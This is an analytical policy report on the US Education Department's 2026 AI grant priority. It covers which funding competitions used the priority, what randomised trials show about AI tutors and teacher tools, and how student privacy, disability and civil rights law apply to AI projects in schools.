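The Department opened the teacher-training competition on April 16, 2026, three days after publishing the AI priority and 27 days before it took effect on May 13. Officials cited the publication date when they listed the competition's priorities, but did not explain why the competition opened before the AI priority took effect.

The likely explanation is that a priority affects an applicant's rights only when the Department scores or rejects applications. The priority had been in force for 19 days by the June 1 deadline. The final wording was public from the start, so applicants knew what they would have to meet. The Department had done much the same a day earlier, when it opened the special education competition using a priority on apprenticeships it had published on April 13.

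The timing is still a little awkward because applicants had to decide in April whether to build an AI component for a rule that was not yet in force. If the Department had delayed or withdrawn the rule, it would have had to amend the notice after some applicants had done the work. But waiting until May 13 and allowing the same 46 days would have moved the deadline to June 28, leaving less time to choose winners before the fiscal year ended on September 30. The other three AI competitions do not have this problem because the Department opened them after May 13.

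### The competitions of April and May 2026

This partial table covers ten competitions that the Department opened between April 15 and May 28, 2026. It leaves out Education Innovation and Research, the TRIO programmes for disadvantaged students, and the college AI grants of January 2026, which came before the final notice.

| Programme and opening date | Money available | AI priority? | Paragraphs | Type | Maximum AI points |
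|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Effective Educator Development, April 16 | $90 million | Yes | (a)(v) | Competitive preference | 5 |
| Strengthening Institutions, May 21 | $366 million | Yes | (a)(i), (iii)–(vii), (ix), (x); (b)(i), (ii), (vi), (ix) | Competitive preference, one of three themes | 5 |
| Open textbooks, May 21 | $7 million | Yes | (b)(iv), (ix) | Competitive preference | 10 |
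| Postsecondary student success, May 28 | $45 million | Yes | (b)(ii), (xi) | Absolute, one of four subjects | None |
| Special education personnel, April 15 | $7.3 million | No | – | – | – |
| Charter schools, grants to states, April 16 | $60 million | No | – | – | – |
| Javits gifted education, April 22 | $9 million | No | – | – | – |
| Training for teachers of English learners, May 15 | $49 million | No | – | – | – |
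| Centres for veteran students, May 21 | $9 million | No | – | – | – |
| Research at historically Black and tribal colleges, May 21 | $15 million | No | – | – | – |

The four competitions with the AI priority offered about $508 million, more than three times as much as the six without it, but none of that money was reserved for AI. Most of it, $366 million, was in the Strengthening Institutions competition, where colleges could earn the same number of points for a different theme. That amount would cover only about a fifth of the cost of the expected 600 awards at $3 million each over five years. The Department warned applicants that later funding was uncertain and encouraged them to spend as much as possible in the first year.

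Across the four competitions, the Department used 14 of the 22 paragraphs. The eight it did not use include two, on age-appropriate teaching methods and universal design for learning, that it had added after public comments. It did use the new catch-all, (b)(xi), within seven weeks of publication. This pattern is partly due to the choice of programmes, since three of the four serve colleges and the other trains educators.

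The Javits programme is the most surprising omission, because it funds better ways to identify and teach gifted pupils, the first group named in part (b) of the AI priority. The Department opened the Javits competition six days after it had used the AI priority for teacher training, so it could have used the priority again. Instead, it offered up to 10 points for mathematics. Applications were due on June 23.

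There is a reasonable case for that choice. The mathematics priority includes ways of identifying gifted pupils, which is half of the programme's purpose, while the AI paragraph covers only teaching and other support. The Department also measures the programme partly by gains on state mathematics tests. A district could propose an AI tutor that teaches algebra to gifted ten-year-olds, but it would earn its bonus for teaching algebra, not for using AI. The Department could have added an invitation for AI projects, which would not have changed any applicant's score.

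In the charter school competition, AI counts indirectly. The U.S. Department of Education's notice *Expanding Opportunity Through Quality Charter Schools Program (CSP)* (2026) offers states up to 5 points for expanding school choice. One way to earn them is through new schools that focus on computer science, which includes AI according to a note in the notice. A state could mention AI-focused schools in its plan, but it could earn the same points with schools for classical education.

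The Department offered other bonuses in two more of the competitions that left AI out. The U.S. Department of Education's *National Professional Development* (2026), for teachers of English learners, gives a bonus for proven literacy methods and state endorsement. A third competition under the *Fund for the Improvement of Postsecondary Education* (2026), for veteran student centres, gives one for career advice, financial tools and job credentials.

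The Teacher Quality Partnership competition, which is not in the table, is harder to reconcile with the executive order behind the AI priority. The order named teacher-training grants under Title II of the Higher Education Act, the law behind the programme. The Department opened the competition on May 7 (U.S. Department of Education, *Teacher Quality Partnership Program*, 2026). *Washington Update*, from NAICU, an association of private colleges, lists the bonus priorities as career pathways, literacy and meaningful learning opportunities, but not AI. The Department's press release names the same three. PolicyRisk's *Education Dept Invites Bids for Grants to Boost Student Success* likewise lists no AI bonus for the Comprehensive Centers, which advise states and school districts.

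Two other competitions came too early for the AI priority, which was still a proposal when the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced them on April 8. One was for children's literacy. The other was for performance-based pay for teachers and school leaders and had $60 million for about 20 awards, according to the listing *Teacher and School Leader Incentive Fund 84.374A*.

Bailey called the AI priority the clearest signal of where the Department wants to steer innovation funding. The ten competitions in the table only modestly support that view. The Department used the AI priority in four of them, its priority on returning education to the states in six, and its priority on career pathways in five. But the table doesn't include Education Innovation and Research, the programme most obviously about innovation, so the comparison is inconclusive.

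### The Labor Department's part

Eight of the ten notices in the table are headed "U.S. Department of Labor on behalf of the U.S. Department of Education". The two departments have an interagency agreement under a law that lets one federal agency buy services from another. In an April 16 press release, the Education Department said Labor would help manage grant funds, advise grantees and connect teacher-training programmes with its own job programmes. Labor also issues the awards for the teacher-training and charter school competitions through its grants system. This is one of ten such agreements, with five agencies, that the administration is using to break up the Education Department.

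The Education Department has kept a large role. Its staff answer applicants' questions, and the supplemental priorities are still the Secretary of Education's. An assistant secretary of Education and one of Labor signed the short Federal Register announcement for teacher training, the Labor official "in concurrence".

The Labor Department's influence is easiest to see in the notes and overviews. The teacher-training, Strengthening Institutions and charter school notices all refer applicants to Labor's separate AI literacy framework. The Strengthening Institutions notice gives applicants the Education Department's definition and encourages them to read the framework. The safest approach is to meet the definition, which is part of the priority, and use the framework for ideas.

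Job training also appears in less obvious places. In the student success competition, the Department notes under the AI priority that college instruction includes Registered Apprenticeships, so an AI tutor for apprentice electricians could qualify. If Strengthening Institutions applicants remain tied after a first tie-break, the Department will favour those that support apprenticeships. In the textbook competition, the Department presented AI-assisted textbooks as a way to advance the administration's workforce strategy.

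Not all of this can be attributed to Labor. The Education Department issued the notice for the special education competition, the one that makes apprenticeships a condition of entry, under its own name. Labor helped to run eight competitions, including all four that used the AI priority, but the other four of the eight did not use it.

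## Choosing an AI project: what the evidence on learning shows

Once applicants know which paragraphs of the priority a competition uses, they still have to choose a project. The Department did not rank the paragraphs by how likely they are to help pupils. Researchers have tested some of the listed uses of AI in several countries, but have hardly tested others. A few results are bad enough to rule out projects that would easily meet the priority.

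### The objections and the Department's answer

Applicants will probably hear from parents the same arguments that opponents of the priority made in the public comments. Some opponents wanted basic skills to come first, or feared harm to children's thinking and emotional development. Many expected AI to reduce pupils' time with teachers and increase their time on screens. Some, citing the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, put screen time at an average of 7.5 hours a day outside school. Others thought research already pointed to worse results. One commenter told the Department it had no right to give children technology that nobody had diligently tested.

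The U.S. Department of Education answered that young people must learn to use AI effectively to compete in "a rapidly evolving technical workforce". It left decisions about screen time to families and educators.

The workforce argument is a good reason for teaching about AI, which is part (a) of the priority. A 16-year-old who will use AI at work should learn what it does well and where it fails. The argument is a much weaker reason for using AI to teach, which is part (b). A nine-year-old who practises fractions with a chatbot is meant to be learning fractions, and if she would learn them better on paper, the needs of future employers are not a reason to use the chatbot. The case for a part (b) teaching project therefore depends on whether pupils learn more with the tool than without it.

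A project's design determines how much screen time it adds. Software that helps a teacher comment on essays adds none for pupils, and a class can study AI-made photographs as printouts. An after-school chatbot club could add three hours a week.

### How much research there is

The most reliable evidence comes from randomised trials, in which a lottery decides who gets a tool. Because the groups differ only by chance, a later difference in scores is probably due to the tool. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect, none of which covered pupils using AI in American schools. In a November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues raised the total to 52, including five new studies of such pupils.

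Researchers have now studied AI in education for teenagers, but have done almost none of this work with young children. Of the 42 studies that Walker and colleagues list on students' own use of AI, none gave a tool to children below sixth grade. The reviewers also could not tell whether any gains last, because few researchers had followed students for long.

Other reviews report harm as well as benefit. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), from Microsoft, which sells a general chatbot, describes damage to memory and critical thinking when students use such chatbots without guidance. According to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, the OECD found that students often produce stronger work with AI, but that the gains frequently disappear, and sometimes reverse, once they lose access.

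### AI tutors that pupils use themselves

The best-known example of such a reversal comes from a large high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two AI tutors there with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty maths classes. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), and a peer-reviewed journal published them in 2025.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took a short exam on similar problems without books or laptops. During practice, one group had only notes and a textbook. Another group also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-4 model. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with correct solutions and a list of common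 mistakes.

The scores come from an earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and the table shows them out of 100. The score for each tool is the score of the group without AI plus the tool's estimated effect.

| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and had almost no effect on exam scores. The trial covered one school. Pupils took each exam straight after practising, so the trial can't show what they remembered a month later.

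A much larger study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), suggests that something similar has happened outside experiments. It analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths program used in American schools and colleges, and compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to work on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31 percent among high school students, 27 percent among college students and 9 percent among middle school students. There was no detectable change among fifth graders.

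The gap did not appear on supervised tests, so students had not simply become faster at word problems. There, college students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If 60 percent had answered correctly before, about 53 percent would do so afterwards. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent. Nobody observed the students using AI, and the 25 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 6,698 answers, but it is hard to think of another cause that would push the two results in opposite directions.

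Trials of guided tutoring have had better results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank trial in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils aged about 15 attended up to twelve 90-minute after-school sessions, where they worked in pairs on English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Teachers supplied the opening instructions and walked around the room keeping pupils on task.

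Their English scores rose by 0.24 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil to roughly the 60th percentile. Scores on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year, rose by 0.21 standard deviations.

The Nigerian result has two weaknesses. The comparison group got no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from up to 18 more hours of supervised English. Many pupils also missed the final test: 36 percent of those offered the programme and half of the comparison group. The researchers still found a benefit after allowing for the missing pupils. The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025) reports that its analysts re-ran the calculations, but this checks the arithmetic and doesn't fix the weaknesses in the comparison. The paper predicts that a full school year would bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, but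 this assumes that every extra session helps as much as the one before, which six weeks of data can't establish.

A trial in Sierra Leone tested an AI chatbot without adding lesson time. Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026) randomly chose half of 48 maths classes to spend two of their four weekly lessons working in pairs with Google's Gemini chatbot. The other classes kept their usual lessons. After eight weeks, the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, although the plausible range ran from almost zero to nearly half a standard deviation. Google makes Gemini and helped run the trial, but it hired an outside organisation to write and score the tests.

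*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful trial for an American school district, conducted in Hamilton County, Tennessee, in March 2026. The researchers gave more than 6,000 middle school pupils the same maths software and switched on an AI tutor for a random half of them. This isolates what the AI adds to videos, practice questions and worked solutions. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly and finished fewer questions, but recovered better from mistakes.

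On a test a week later, the AI tutor made no clear difference overall. It may have helped pupils who also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. They scored about three percentage points higher on one practised topic than pupils who had the same rule but no AI tutor, a difference that could well be due to chance. But pupils practised for only one class period, so a longer trial might show a larger effect.

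The AI tutors looked most effective where pupils would otherwise have had no extra help or only ordinary lessons, and least effective where pupils would have had good software anyway. A district that already pays for such software should expect less from adding a chatbot than the African results suggest.

These trials also lend some support to the commenters who wanted basic skills first. In both Nigeria and Sierra Leone, pupils who started out stronger gained more, which is a concern for projects under paragraph (b)(ii), meant for pupils who are behind. But stronger pupils don't always gain more. Walker and colleagues describe a trial with 770 high school pupils in Taiwan who all had the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course. When software chose each pupil's next problem based on signs of how the pupil was learning, scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and beginners gained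 the most.

### Why practice scores can rise while learning falls

A practice score earned with a chatbot measures the pupil and the chatbot together. On the exam, only the pupil's share is left.

Bastani and colleagues considered whether GPT Base left pupils worse off because it taught them mistakes or because they used it as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. The most common message pupils typed was "What is the answer?", so the researchers put that question to GPT Base ten times for each practice problem. It was right only 51 percent of the time. If wrong answers had misled pupils, exam scores should have dropped most on the problems that GPT Base got wrong. The researchers found no such pattern for errors of reasoning, which made up most of its mistakes, and a weak one for arithmetic errors. They concluded that pupils did worse mainly because they used the chatbot as a crutch.

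Newer models may not solve the problem. A chatbot that is always right won't teach students mistakes, but it makes it even easier for them to rely on it instead of learning to do the work themselves.

The pupils missed what psychologists call "desirable difficulties", which are challenges during practice that lower a learner's performance at the time but improve what the learner remembers later. Because these challenges feel less effective, pupils are poor judges of their own learning. In Turkey, the GPT Base group didn't notice that it had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group believed it had done better on the exam when it hadn't. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in England in which 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 preferred studying with a chatbot to taking notes, but learned less from it. A survey showing that pupils like an AI tool is therefore almost worthless as evidence in an application.

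Several design choices seem to reduce the harm. GPT Tutor withheld answers and worked from solutions that teachers had checked. The Tennessee software made pupils solve new problems before they could move on, so copying an answer didn't let them advance. In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, teachers set the task and stayed in the room.

Withholding answers is not enough to improve learning, and in some cases it may not help at all. GPT Tutor prevented the damage but produced no gain on the exam. In one American trial covered by Walker and colleagues, 199 college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the answer with an explanation than from one that started with hints. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with ordinary AI tools scored 0.25 standard deviations higher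 than those without, and the gain was still there a week later. It lasted better among students who had used AI mainly for explanations than among those who had used it to draft their essays. The same tool may work well for adults who want to understand a topic but not for bored 15-year-olds who use it to finish early.

Suppose a district wants an AI tutor for pupils who failed algebra. It could have teachers load the tutor with worked solutions and typical errors, require pupils to solve three new problems in a row before moving on, and have a staff member supervise each session. Most importantly, it could give a short weekly quiz without the tutor. If practice scores rise but quiz scores stay flat, the district will know within a month that pupils are relying on the tutor.

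### AI that helps a human tutor or teacher

Keeping an adult between the AI and the pupil avoids much of this problem. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) tested a tool that suggests to online tutors, mid-session, what to ask or explain next. The two-month trial involved about 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils from schools with many poor families. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic. The benefit was largest for pupils of less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, the opposite of what GPT Base did in Turkey.

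The tool costs about $20 per tutor a year, but the gain is modest. The researchers roughly estimated that a full year of use would raise scores on a standard test by 0.024 standard deviations, about a tenth of the Sierra Leone result. The $20 price applies only if a district already has tutors.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in five British secondary schools. An AI model wrote the messages in online maths chats, and a human tutor checked each one before the pupil saw it. Pupils who received these messages then solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for pupils whose tutors wrote their own. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because the trial had only 165 pupils and the makers of the model and the maths platform ran it. The staffing cost also remains, since a person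 still reads every message.

Other tools give teachers feedback or information. On the whole, in the trials summarised by Walker and colleagues, these tools changed how adults taught more reliably than they improved pupils' learning. Software that analysed recorded lessons led 369 American maths and science teachers to ask 20 percent more questions that probe pupils' thinking, but didn't noticeably change how much pupils talked or how they reasoned. When teachers received AI summaries of homework, their pupils started and completed more assignments, but their scores didn't improve. Teaching assistants at an American university gave nearly twice as much feedback with AI suggestions, and students wrote better revisions but did no better on a later test. However, weekly AI progress reports to home tutors in South Korea raised pupils' results.

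Paragraph (b)(vii) also covers using such software to evaluate teachers, which none of these trials tested. A teacher might try a new question because a private report suggested it, but behave quite differently if the same report affected her job.

### Lesson planning and paperwork

AI can save teachers time. In a trial with 259 science teachers in 68 English schools, also covered by Walker and colleagues, those who used ChatGPT with a guide for ten weeks spent 25 fewer minutes a week preparing lessons, a reduction of 31 percent. The researchers detected no drop in the quality of the lesson plans, but they did not follow the pupils.

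*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports a trial that gave a random group of teachers in a Turkish chain of private schools an AI assistant for one semester in spring 2025. The trial covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in grades 5 to 12. Most teachers with the assistant used it to write lecture material, syllabuses and exercises. Motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations among pupils whose teachers had the assistant, although nobody had told the pupils about the AI. Average exam scores did not change overall, but they fell among pupils of teachers whose earlier results had been below the median.

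Sungu's explanation, in FutureEd's *From the Field*, is that teachers accepted what the AI produced with "very minimal interaction", so the materials weren't good enough. This fits the records of how they used the assistant, but it remains a guess because the trial had no group of teachers who edited their AI materials carefully. An applicant can still act on it cheaply by limiting the tool to tasks such as quiz questions and asking teachers to rework what it writes.

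This is also the best evidence so far on the commenters' fear of emotional harm, although the pupils did not use the AI themselves. Researchers know little about how regular use of AI for schoolwork affects children's feelings or friendships. In some trials, well-being apps helped college students feel more resilient and connected, but those trials did not test schoolwork tools or include children.

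None of the 52 studies directly tested AI for office work, such as writing letters home or making timetables. An applicant needs less proof for this kind of project because it is promising only to save time. A district could have staff log their hours on a task for a month before they get the software and a month after. It should also decide in advance how to use the saved hours, or pupils may not notice any benefit.

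### Teaching about AI and training teachers

The Stanford reviews cover AI tools, so they don't show whether a course in AI literacy works. The Nigerian trial provides some indirect evidence, because its final test included questions on AI. Scores on those questions rose by 0.31 standard deviations, more than English scores did. The pupils' first session covered the chatbot's uses and risks, including made-up answers and over-reliance. But the comparison group had no lessons on AI, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether a pupil would catch a false answer in real life.

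The November review includes two small American trials. Among 179 undergraduates, mostly engineers, those who were better at writing instructions for ChatGPT and checking its output learned more with it. This suggests AI literacy could make other AI projects work better, although these students may also have differed in other ways. In a class of 42, students who had to answer a question themselves before consulting AI rated the AI as less credible than students with unrestricted access did. Teachers could use this routine at no cost.

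Teacher training is harder to judge because researchers have usually tested it together with an AI tool. Teachers in Nigeria had three days of training and those in England had a written guide, so nobody can separate the effect of the preparation from that of the chatbot. In Sierra Leone, teachers in both groups took the same one-day course, so the difference in scores reflects the use of Gemini and not the course alone.

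The Department's 2026 teacher-training competition gave points for helping teachers bring the basics of AI into their own subjects, not for preparing them to supervise a chatbot lesson, so none of this training quite matches what it rewarded. An applicant with 60 teachers to train could provide some of the missing evidence by choosing 30 at random for the first summer and training the others a year later. Comparing the two groups' pupils before the second group is trained, on a task such as finding the errors in an AI-written lab report, would show whether the training helped pupils.

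### The federal evidence tiers

Some competitions require applicants to cite research, and the Department grades it by definitions in its general grant regulations, at 34 CFR 77.1. Each tier needs a statistically significant positive effect, meaning one too large to put down to chance, on an outcome the project is supposed to improve. An applicant can rely on a suitable report from the What Works Clearinghouse, the Department's service for reviewing education research, or on a single study that meets these conditions:

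| Tier | Type of study | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Promising | At least a comparison that uses statistics to adjust for differences between groups | None on size or place |
| Moderate | A randomised trial, or a careful comparison of matched groups, that meets Clearinghouse standards, with or without reservations | At least 350 people at more than one site; no overriding negative effect; overlap with the project's population or setting |
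| Strong | An experiment, usually a randomised trial, that meets the standards without reservations | As for moderate, but overlap with both population and setting |

A weaker standard, "demonstrates a rationale", requires only that research suggest a key part of the project is likely to work.

For example, a district might want to use Coursemojo with its sixth-graders. This AI tool questions pupils about what they read in English lessons and gives feedback on their answers. Walker and colleagues list a study of 2,045 sixth-graders in 12 schools, in which users scored about eight points higher than similar pupils on Tennessee's state English test.

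The study was not randomised, so it can't reach the strong tier, but it may reach moderate. The sample is far above 350, and the pupils match the ones the district would serve. The number of sites needs checking, because the regulation's examples of a site include a city or a school district, so 12 schools in one district may count as one site. But the regulation allows studies of the same practice to be combined when counting sites, and a second study found that Coursemojo users in 13 schools scored higher on the Texas state test. If the Department agrees that both studies meet the Clearinghouse's standards, the district has moderate evidence for this use of Coursemojo, but not for using it to teach algebra.

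A study's size alone does not qualify it for an evidence tier. The Tennessee maths trial was randomized and had over 6,000 pupils, but its gain on the later test fell just short of statistical significance, so that result would not count even as promising evidence. The trial also took place in a single school district.

Many AI products don't qualify for any tier because nobody has compared their users with similar pupils who went without. Others have only satisfaction surveys, or trials of a rival product. Software also changes faster than researchers can publish. Google replaced the Gemini model partway through the Sierra Leone trial, and GPT-4, which the Turkish trial used, is now several generations old. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), an evaluation of a science tutor for English pupils, argues for short, repeated randomised trials that keep up with changes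 to the product.

Trials of older AI models may still be informative. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference in results between ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, perhaps because ordinary coursework rarely needed the stronger model. This is some reason to think teaching design matters more than the model version, though both versions are now old.

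A simpler option is to base the evidence claim on a practice instead of a product, since the tiers apply to a key part of the project, which can be either. Oreopoulos and colleagues note that tutoring by trained people has a long record of large gains. A district could base its claim on frequent human tutoring during the school day and add an AI assistant for the tutors. The claim is honest only if the tutors do the teaching, so a reviewer should reject it if the budget pays for 2,000 chatbot licences and two tutors.

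### Ranking the uses

The ranking below is based on how well trials support each use, with more weight on unaided learning than on practice scores or time saved. It leaves out paragraphs (a)(ix), (a)(x), (b)(v), (b)(vi) and (b)(xi), which are too broad to match to particular trials.

| Rank | Use | Main paragraphs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI suggestions for human tutors | (b)(ii), (ix) | A large American trial with a small gain, and a small British one |
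| 2 | AI tutors with teacher guidance and limits on giving answers | (b)(ii), (iv), (ix) | Many trials; good results in Africa, little or no gain over ordinary software in Tennessee |
| 3 | Feedback and progress reports for teachers | (b)(iv), (vii) | Teachers change what they do; pupils' scores usually don't |
| 4 | Lesson planning | (b)(viii) | Saves time, but one trial found lower motivation among pupils |
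| 5 | Courses in AI literacy | (a)(i)–(iii), (vii), (viii) | Indirect evidence, mainly from Nigeria |
| 6 | Training teachers about AI | (a)(iv)–(vi), (xi) | The trials here tested training only together with a tool |
| 7 | Gifted pupils, pupils with disabilities, universal design, career advice and office work | (b)(i), (iii), (viii)–(x) | No direct test among the 52 studies |

AI help for human tutors ranks narrowly ahead of AI tutors because its trial compared it with the same tutoring without AI, and because a person can stop a bad suggestion before it reaches a child. AI tutors have been tested in many more trials, but the results vary so much with the design that the average is of little use to a district.

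Of the AI uses covered here, an unrestricted chatbot for practice or homework has the worst record with school pupils. An applicant should leave it out, even though it would meet paragraph (b)(iv) as easily as a carefully designed tutor would.

AI literacy and teacher training rank low because tests of them are missing, not because the results were bad. A course about AI can be worthwhile without raising maths scores, but it has to teach pupils something about AI that they wouldn't have picked up on their own. An applicant can check this by testing pupils before and after the course, along with a comparison class that takes it later.

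## Protecting pupils and their data when the priority sets no rules

An applicant has to decide what data its AI tool may collect, who may use the data and what to tell parents. The AI priority sets no rules on these points, so a grantee has to work out its duties from privacy, disability and civil rights law, federal grant regulations and state law.

### The requests and the refusal

Many commenters wanted schools to get parents' consent before using AI tools, and some wanted the Department to require that parents be notified and allowed to opt out. Others asked that the companies selling the tools disclose how they collect, protect and destroy pupils' data and whether they train AI models on it. Commenters also proposed mandatory bias tests and recognised cybersecurity standards.

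One argument for federal rules is that the government can reasonably set minimum conditions on the projects it pays for. Parents can't easily protect their children alone, because a pupil can't switch classes whenever the district signs a contract with a vendor. A district with 900 pupils also has little leverage over a large technology company. If every grantee had to obtain the same promise not to train models on pupils' work, vendors would have to make that promise or lose the grantees' business.

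The U.S. Department of Education replied that safety and communication about technology are "optimally decided at the state and local level". There are good arguments for this position, though the Department made few of them. States already have their own privacy laws, and a national consent form might conflict with some of them. Requiring consent could also mean that pupils whose parents never return the form miss out on tutoring they badly need. And a rule in the priority would bind only the winners of certain competitions, while a neighboring district could buy the same chatbot with local money and ignore the rule. The Department can still write conditions into an individual application notice, as it did with accessibility in the 2026 textbook competition.

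But many districts lack the staff to make these decisions well, and the federal government has cut the help it gave them. It closed the Department's Office of Educational Technology in March 2025, and cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency ended a programme that warned schools of attacks and helped them respond. K-12 Dive reported that over 400 district leaders asked Congress to restore this support. When the Federal Communications Commission offered $200 million to protect school and library networks, applicants requested $3.7 billion.

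The administration has also not consistently left states free to decide. In July 2025, the White House warned in its AI Action Plan that states with "burdensome AI regulations" might lose federal AI funding, according to F3 Law's *Federal Government Provides Education Guidance on AI Funding and Action Plan* (2025). A state legislator who wants a strict consent law has to weigh that warning against the Department's assurance that the decision belongs to the state.

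The Department's other argument, that existing law already covers many of the commenters' concerns, can be checked law by law.

### Student records: FERPA

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers schools and colleges that take federal money. They generally need written consent from a parent, or from a student who is 18 or in college, before releasing records that identify the student.

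One exception to FERPA's consent requirement covers most AI tools. A school can share records without consent if the company does work that school staff would otherwise do, the school keeps direct control over how the company uses the records, and the company uses them only for that work. A district that buys an AI tutor therefore doesn't usually need parents' consent under FERPA, though some commenters told the Department that FERPA makes consent essential. Parents also have no FERPA right to opt out of the tutor.

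Enforcement of the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) is weak. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), parents can't sue a school for breaking the law. They can complain to the Department's Student Privacy Policy Office, which can investigate and, if the school won't comply, withhold federal funds. A vendor that misuses records faces a ban of at least five years on receiving more records from that school, but no fine. Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Making EdTech Companies Liable Under FERPA* argues that Congress should hold vendors directly responsible.

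FERPA restricts training AI models on pupils' work but does not rule it out. Suppose a 14-year-old submits an essay to an AI writing tutor. The company that runs the tutor can use the essay to give her feedback. Training a commercial model is a different purpose, so the company shouldn't use an essay that identifies her for that. But if its contract lets it use data "to improve its services", it is less clear whether training is allowed. And once the company has removed everything that could identify her, FERPA no longer applies to the essay.

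It is also unclear how much of what an AI tool collects counts as a student record. Clarke (2026) notes that learning platforms record how long a pupil hesitates before answering, as well as patterns that correlate with emotional states. The FERPA regulations, which the Department last changed significantly in 2011, contain no clear cybersecurity requirements.

The Department itself seems to think the existing regulations are not enough. Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) lists a FERPA proposal planned for September 2026 that would cover the definition of student records and disclosures to vendors.

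*Trump Admin. Turns to Student Privacy Laws in Gender Identity Fights* (Walsh, 2026) reports that federal officials increasingly cite these laws in disputes with districts over gender identity. *New DOJ Opinion Signals Stepped-Up FERPA and PPRA Enforcement*, from the superintendents' association AASA, covers a Justice Department opinion on parents' access to records and on consent for surveys. This federal attention to student privacy could affect AI projects too. A district should be ready to show parents their child's chatbot transcripts, and it should get legal advice before using a tool that asks pupils about their mental health or family life.

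### Children under 13: COPPA

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) binds companies, not schools. It applies to companies that aim online services at children under 13 or know that their online services collect data from children that young. The company must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects the data. Parents can review the data, have it deleted and stop further collection. The company must keep the data secure and can't demand more data than an activity reasonably requires.

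The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) strengthened these duties, and companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes. The rule now covers biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, which matters for software that listens to children read. Companies can't keep children's data indefinitely, although K-12 Dive noted that the rule sets no maximum period. Dupree and Bates (2026) warned in *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect* that companies that missed the deadline now face enforcement.

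The amended COPPA rule is stricter than FERPA on AI training. A company needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the Commission has said that training AI is not integral. The rule is less clear about companies using the data to improve their own models. COPPA does not protect children aged 13 or older.

The Commission proposed letting schools authorise data collection in place of parents, but dropped the idea to avoid conflicting with the Education Department's planned changes to FERPA. For now, it follows its older guidance, which lets a school consent for parents if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. Under that condition, a school can agree to an AI tutor for a class of ten-year-olds without asking their parents.

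### Disability law

Public schools can't exclude disabled pupils from their programmes, and this rule already applies to AI tools. In 2024 the Justice Department added a technical standard for websites and apps, WCAG 2.1 Level AA. Among other things, it requires text descriptions of images and controls that work from a keyboard. The standard applies to anything a district provides through a contract or licence, including a vendor's chatbot.

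Districts do not have to meet the standard yet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the deadline for places with at least 50,000 people from April 24, 2026, to April 26, 2027. Smaller places have until April 26, 2028. The deadline depends on the number of residents, not pupils, so a district with 7,000 pupils may face the earlier date.

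School associations had asked for more time because districts lack money and staff, and one warned that rushing would lead to box-ticking. Accessibility groups opposed any delay and argued that even complex learning technology can be accessible if designers plan for it from the start. The deadlines could change again, and according to AASA's *DOJ Delays Website Accessibility Compliance for 1 Year* (2026), the Justice Department is considering a further rule that could revise what schools must do.

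A three-year grant awarded in late 2026 would run past both deadlines, so it makes sense to buy a tool that already meets the standard. Grantees should also be careful about using AI to create accessible materials. A member of Congress told the Justice Department that current AI can't reliably convert science and maths materials at scale without human checks.

The technical standard covers whether a pupil can operate a tool, not whether the tool assesses the pupil fairly. A reading app could meet the standard and still rate a child with a stammer as a poor reader. The general ban on disability discrimination covers that problem but doesn't require anyone to check for it before pupils use the app.

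### Civil rights law

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. When the Department published the AI priority, its Title VI regulations also covered disparate impact, which occurs when a policy applies the same rules to everyone but harms one group more than others without sufficient justification.

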